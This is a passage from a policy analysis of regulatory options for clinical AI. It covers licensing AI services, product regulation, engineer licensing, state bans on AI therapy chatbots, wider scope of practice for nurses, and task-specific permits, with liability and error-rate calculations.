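The best argument for the bill is that people already get medical advice from software that has no license, no insurance and no legal duty to them. Under the bill, a patient who reasonably relied on a licensed service would have a legal relationship with it, as with a doctor. The company would owe the patient loyalty and could not show advertisements during a consultation. But the bill would exempt software that only advises patients about chronic or non-urgent conditions, so it would not cover many of the consumer apps its supporters criticize.

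Several other details weaken the safeguards:

- A service that sees 1,000 patients a day could treat 90,000 during a default license, before any official had approved it.
- Caps on patient numbers would not apply to people with a severe condition or several chronic ones, or to those who cannot get a timely appointment, if a physician refers them or attests to their need. Some of these patients are the ones for whom an untested system is most dangerous.
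- The state could adopt a rule that materially restricts what the AI may do only if six of nine board members agreed. Only four seats are reserved for clinicians and one for a member of the public, so those five could not pass a restriction even if they were unanimous.
- The company would have to keep a copy of each version of its software for two years, so that investigators could replay a decision. This would not cover components it cannot access, such as another company's language model, which may be the part that made the decision.

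The company and its insurer would pay for harm. The bill's example of adequate insurance is $1 million per claim and $3 million in total, which is typical for a physician. If a faulty update injured 50 patients, each with losses of $300,000, the claims would total $15 million and such a policy would cover a fifth of that. The bill would let the state consider the number of patients and require more coverage.

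During the provisional period, the bill would also cap damages for pain and other non-financial losses, except in cases such as gross negligence. A woman who loses a pregnancy because software renewed her lisinopril may have small medical bills and no lost wages, so the cap would apply to nearly all of her claim.

The medical director would not automatically be liable for the AI's decisions. England's regulator, by contrast, kept named solicitors accountable at the debt-recovery firm Garfield.

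Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026 and that the institute published another revision in September. ALEC, an organization of mostly conservative state legislators, posted a draft of the same bill for discussion as the *Clinical AI Services Act*. AFT, a union that represents nurses, reports in *Healthcare workers warn* that critics fear autonomous systems would take over clinicians' work and weaken protections for patients. The union has jobs to protect, but the objections above do not depend on its motives.

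The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs if the FDA has authorized the system and the state permits it. *Automating Licensed Professions* (Workman, 2026) points out that the bill does not address who is liable when the AI is wrong.

### Keeping AI a product

Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA, rejects the comparison with clinicians. In JAMA Health Forum in September 2026, he set out six principles for overseeing AI agents. Nonalgorithmic describes several of them. He notes that an agent is "a technology product sold for profit" and can affect more people in a day than any clinician. He therefore wants regulators to check the seller's claims independently. He also wants them to consider the conditions of use, because an agent that adjusts blood-pressure drugs on a physician's recommendation may be safer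 than the same software sold to anyone who wants it.

This approach suits the way software fails. A bad update can harm everyone who uses the product, not just one doctor's patients, and product regulators have experience with recalls. But the FDA mainly controls what a company may sell and claim, and has much less power over what happens in a clinic afterwards. Researchers interviewed by Penn LDI similarly object that reviewers examine the model, while the clinical risk arises where people use it. Sharfstein wants clinicians and professional organizations to work with developers to define which patients an agent serves and how it relates to human clinicians. But a professional society, unlike a licensing board, cannot stop a clinic that ignores its advice.

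The AMA also opposes licensing AI as a clinician, and it headlined one announcement "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI" (AMA). Its October 2026 framework does use the word "licensure", but according to Nonalgorithmic, a footnote defines this as authorization to operate "in a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine". The AMA thinks an AI should earn this authorization through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance.

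In practice, Bressman and his co-authors want something similar, since they would also test the AI, limit its functions and keep monitoring it. The sharper disagreement is with the Cicero Institute, which would make the AI company a provider that other licensing boards could not restrict and that insurers could not refuse to pay merely because it uses AI. Physicians have a financial interest in opposing this, as AI companies do in supporting it.

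The AMA would divide liability according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent the harm. Suppose a patient suffers kidney damage after an AI-assisted prescription renewal. The developer would be liable if the software was never designed to check kidney results, the hospital if it had failed to connect its laboratory records, and the physician if they saw an alarming result and approved the renewal anyway. This principle is fair, but the patient may not know which of the three happened, and each defendant has a reason to blame the others. For systems that act before a clinician's review, Utah's draft law would let the patient recover all damages from any one defendant.

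Product regulation can also leave a patient with no one to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state lawsuits over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Most AI devices go through less strict review, which gives their manufacturers much weaker protection from lawsuits. A stricter review of autonomous AI could give its manufacturers the stronger protection unless Congress decided otherwise.

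### Licensing the people who build it

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes licensing AI engineers rather than AI systems. Engineers would need standardized training and a license to build commercial AI products, would have to meet technical and ethical standards, and could lose their livelihood for careless work. Sharma's main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers built to help with COVID-19. Researchers found basic errors in how the developers had trained or tested the tools, and none were ready for use on patients, though some hospitals were already using them.

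A license could give an engineer a reason to refuse an unsafe order, as it does when an engineer seals a bridge design. But it is hard to decide whose license should be at stake for an AI product. A bridge has an engineer in responsible charge, while an AI product may contain a model from another company, data from a third and code that another AI wrote. The state could require one engineer to sign for the whole product, but that person would need to understand parts that nobody in the company built. Programmers also showed little interest in the former US licensing exam in software engineering. Sharma would let the profession set its own standards, which raises Leland's worry that professions set entry requirements too high.

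### Keeping the task for people

Some legislatures have decided that AI should not do certain work at all. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

California nearly joined them with Senate Bill 903, which would have barred anyone from offering psychotherapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it. As Nonalgorithmic explains, an AI could have scored a standard mental health questionnaire and sent the result to a professional, but it could not have judged from the score how ill the person was or how urgently they needed care. It could have talked with patients on its own only if the FDA had authorized it for that use, and even then it could not have made decisions about therapy.

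The bill passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026. The legislative session ended in November, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

Therapy is a strong case for this kind of rule because much of the danger depends on who is using the software. Sharfstein's example is a counseling agent that helps in moderation but may do harm when someone talks to it for more than 12 hours a day. A therapist could recognize that as a warning sign. Software could count the hours too, but a company that earns more from heavy use has a reason to tolerate it.

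The strongest objection to a ban on AI therapy bots is that there are too few therapists. The office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, acknowledges in *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers. TechNet, a technology industry group, said the bill would put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of screening tools. Friedman's point about licensing physicians also applies, because a fair test of a ban has to count the people left without a therapist.

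Whether a ban helps those people depends on what they do instead. If they turn to a general-purpose chatbot that nobody markets as therapy, they may get less protection than from a specialized tool that a regulator has tested. Nobody yet knows how many people in the seven states do this. The California bill's sponsors would also have gained from less competition. They included therapists' and psychologists' associations and a health workers' union, according to the California Legislature's *Mental health professionals*.

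When a professional uses AI as such a rule allows, the professional and the employer remain liable for the care. A patient harmed by an illegal chatbot might sue its maker. Under the California bill, licensing boards and enforcement agencies would have pursued the violation, but their actions would not necessarily have compensated anyone.

Newsom also vetoed AB 2575, which was meant to protect clinicians who override AI advice and addressed responsibility when they follow it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he signed two other bills that leave professional judgment with the clinician. The veto meant that a California nurse in Adam Hart's position, told to give fluids because of an alert, did not gain AB 2575's intended protection for disagreeing.

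### Letting nurses and physician associates do more

The American Academy of Physician Associates draws the opposite conclusion from the shortage. It supported a white paper, announced in West Health's *New White Paper Urges Policymakers to Modernize Practice Laws* (2025), which argues that outdated supervision rules will keep AI from easing a projected shortage of 3.2 million US health workers. The paper argues that states should let physician associates and nurse practitioners work to the full extent of their training, which would also let them use AI more widely.

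One advantage of this proposal over licensing software is that the worker already has a license, and both the worker and the employer carry ordinary malpractice insurance, so an injured patient has someone to sue. There is also fairly good evidence that nurses do as well as doctors in routine primary care, with or without AI.

The argument from AI for a wider scope of practice is weaker. The paper's first priorities are software that writes notes, coordinates care and delivers training, all of which nurses can use without a wider scope. AI-assisted diagnosis, which might justify one, is among the more complex uses that come later. No trial has yet shown that AI closes the gap between nurse practitioners and physicians on complicated emergency patients, where Chan and Chen found the largest differences. Removing the supervising doctor would also remove someone who might catch the AI's mistakes.

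A 2025 Texas law, as described by the AMA, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they work within the scope of their existing license and tell the patient, among other conditions. A state could start with a rule like this and later widen a profession's scope to include a particular task if a trial of that task supported it.

### A permit for one task with one tool

Pilots need a license and, for each model of large aircraft, a separate qualification called a type rating. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, suggests something similar for professionals who work with AI. A nurse might hold a nursing license plus a permit to renew blood-pressure drugs with a particular program. Lovén also suggests audits of the whole process and credentials that make the holder strictly liable for any AI output they sign. These are brief suggestions in an opinion article, and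 Lovén acknowledges that nobody has worked them out systematically for medicine, law or engineering.

A small Kenyan project required health workers to qualify before using an AI program. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes AIFYA, a tablet program that gives advice on sick newborns based on Kenya's national protocols. Nurses, clinical officers and other staff at public hospitals in Bungoma County took a two-day course on the program and the protocols, and the 50 who scored at least 80 percent on a test qualified as users. Trained colleagues coached new staff. Users had to acknowledge, change or reject each recommendation before going on, and the program recorded their choice.

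Two specialists in newborn care rated the program's advice in 118 cases, and a third settled disagreements. They judged it correct in 88, partly correct in 18 and wrong in 12, where "wrong" meant possibly unsafe or contrary to the guidelines. In a group of 40 difficult cases about doses and fluids, most of the problems involved extremely premature babies. The researchers chose the cases deliberately and the specialists knew that the advice came from AI, so the share of wrong advice may differ in daily use.

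The program also linked each recommendation to a page of the protocols, and 96 percent of the links supported the advice. The links make a quick check possible, but a nurse who follows one could confirm that the protocol recommends the drug without noticing that the dose is wrong for a baby who weighs 900 grams.

Staff used the program for more than 500 newborns in ten months, and 92 percent of the 33 workers surveyed found it useful. The project had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether babies did better or whether the course made a difference. Kuria and colleagues also did not examine whether workers followed the advice, although the program had recorded what they did. The permit certified that 50 people had passed a test, but nobody knows how often they catch errors.

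If an AI is wrong in 10 percent of cases and the workers checking it change 2 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones, their review reduces errors only if they catch more than 18 percent of its mistakes. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, who caught about 20 percent, would barely meet that threshold. If an update cut the AI's error rate to 5 percent, the threshold would rise to 38 percent, and the same workers would introduce more errors than they caught. A permit of this kind would therefore have to depend on the version of the software.

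A better test would measure how many AI errors a candidate catches. Suppose a candidate reviews a set of cases in which the examiners have planted 20 AI errors, and must find at least 10. Someone who catches 60 percent of errors on average would pass about 87 percent of the time, while someone who catches 20 percent would pass less than 1 percent of the time. The set would also need many correct answers, because otherwise a candidate could pass by rejecting everything. If license holders had to repeat the test every year or two, with some cases to solve without AI, a board could also see whether they were losing the ability to work without it.

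Narrow permits have two serious drawbacks. First, a clinic may use a dozen AI tools that change every few months, while airlines use a few types of aircraft for decades. Retesting nurses on every update would take up much of the time the tools save. Second, a permit covers only cases that belong to the task, and recognizing a case that doesn't can require broader training. A nurse with a permit for renewals still has to realize that a patient's swollen lips may signal an emergency.

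Strict liability means that the signer pays for harm even if they were not careless. Suppose a nurse signs 5,000 AI renewals a year, one in 5,000 seriously harms a patient, and the average loss is $100,000. The expected cost is $100,000 a year, or $20 per renewal. If only one in 500,000 causes harm, the cost per renewal falls to 20 cents. These invented numbers illustrate the rule's appeal, which is that it makes an unsafe service expensive without requiring a regulator to find out how unsafe it is.

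Few nurses could pay such a claim, so in practice the employer or its insurer would have to. That may be an improvement, since the employer decides how many renewals the nurse must sign in an hour. But neither the nurse nor the employer can repair the software. The employer could try to recover the money from the developer, but business software contracts usually cap the seller's liability at its fees.
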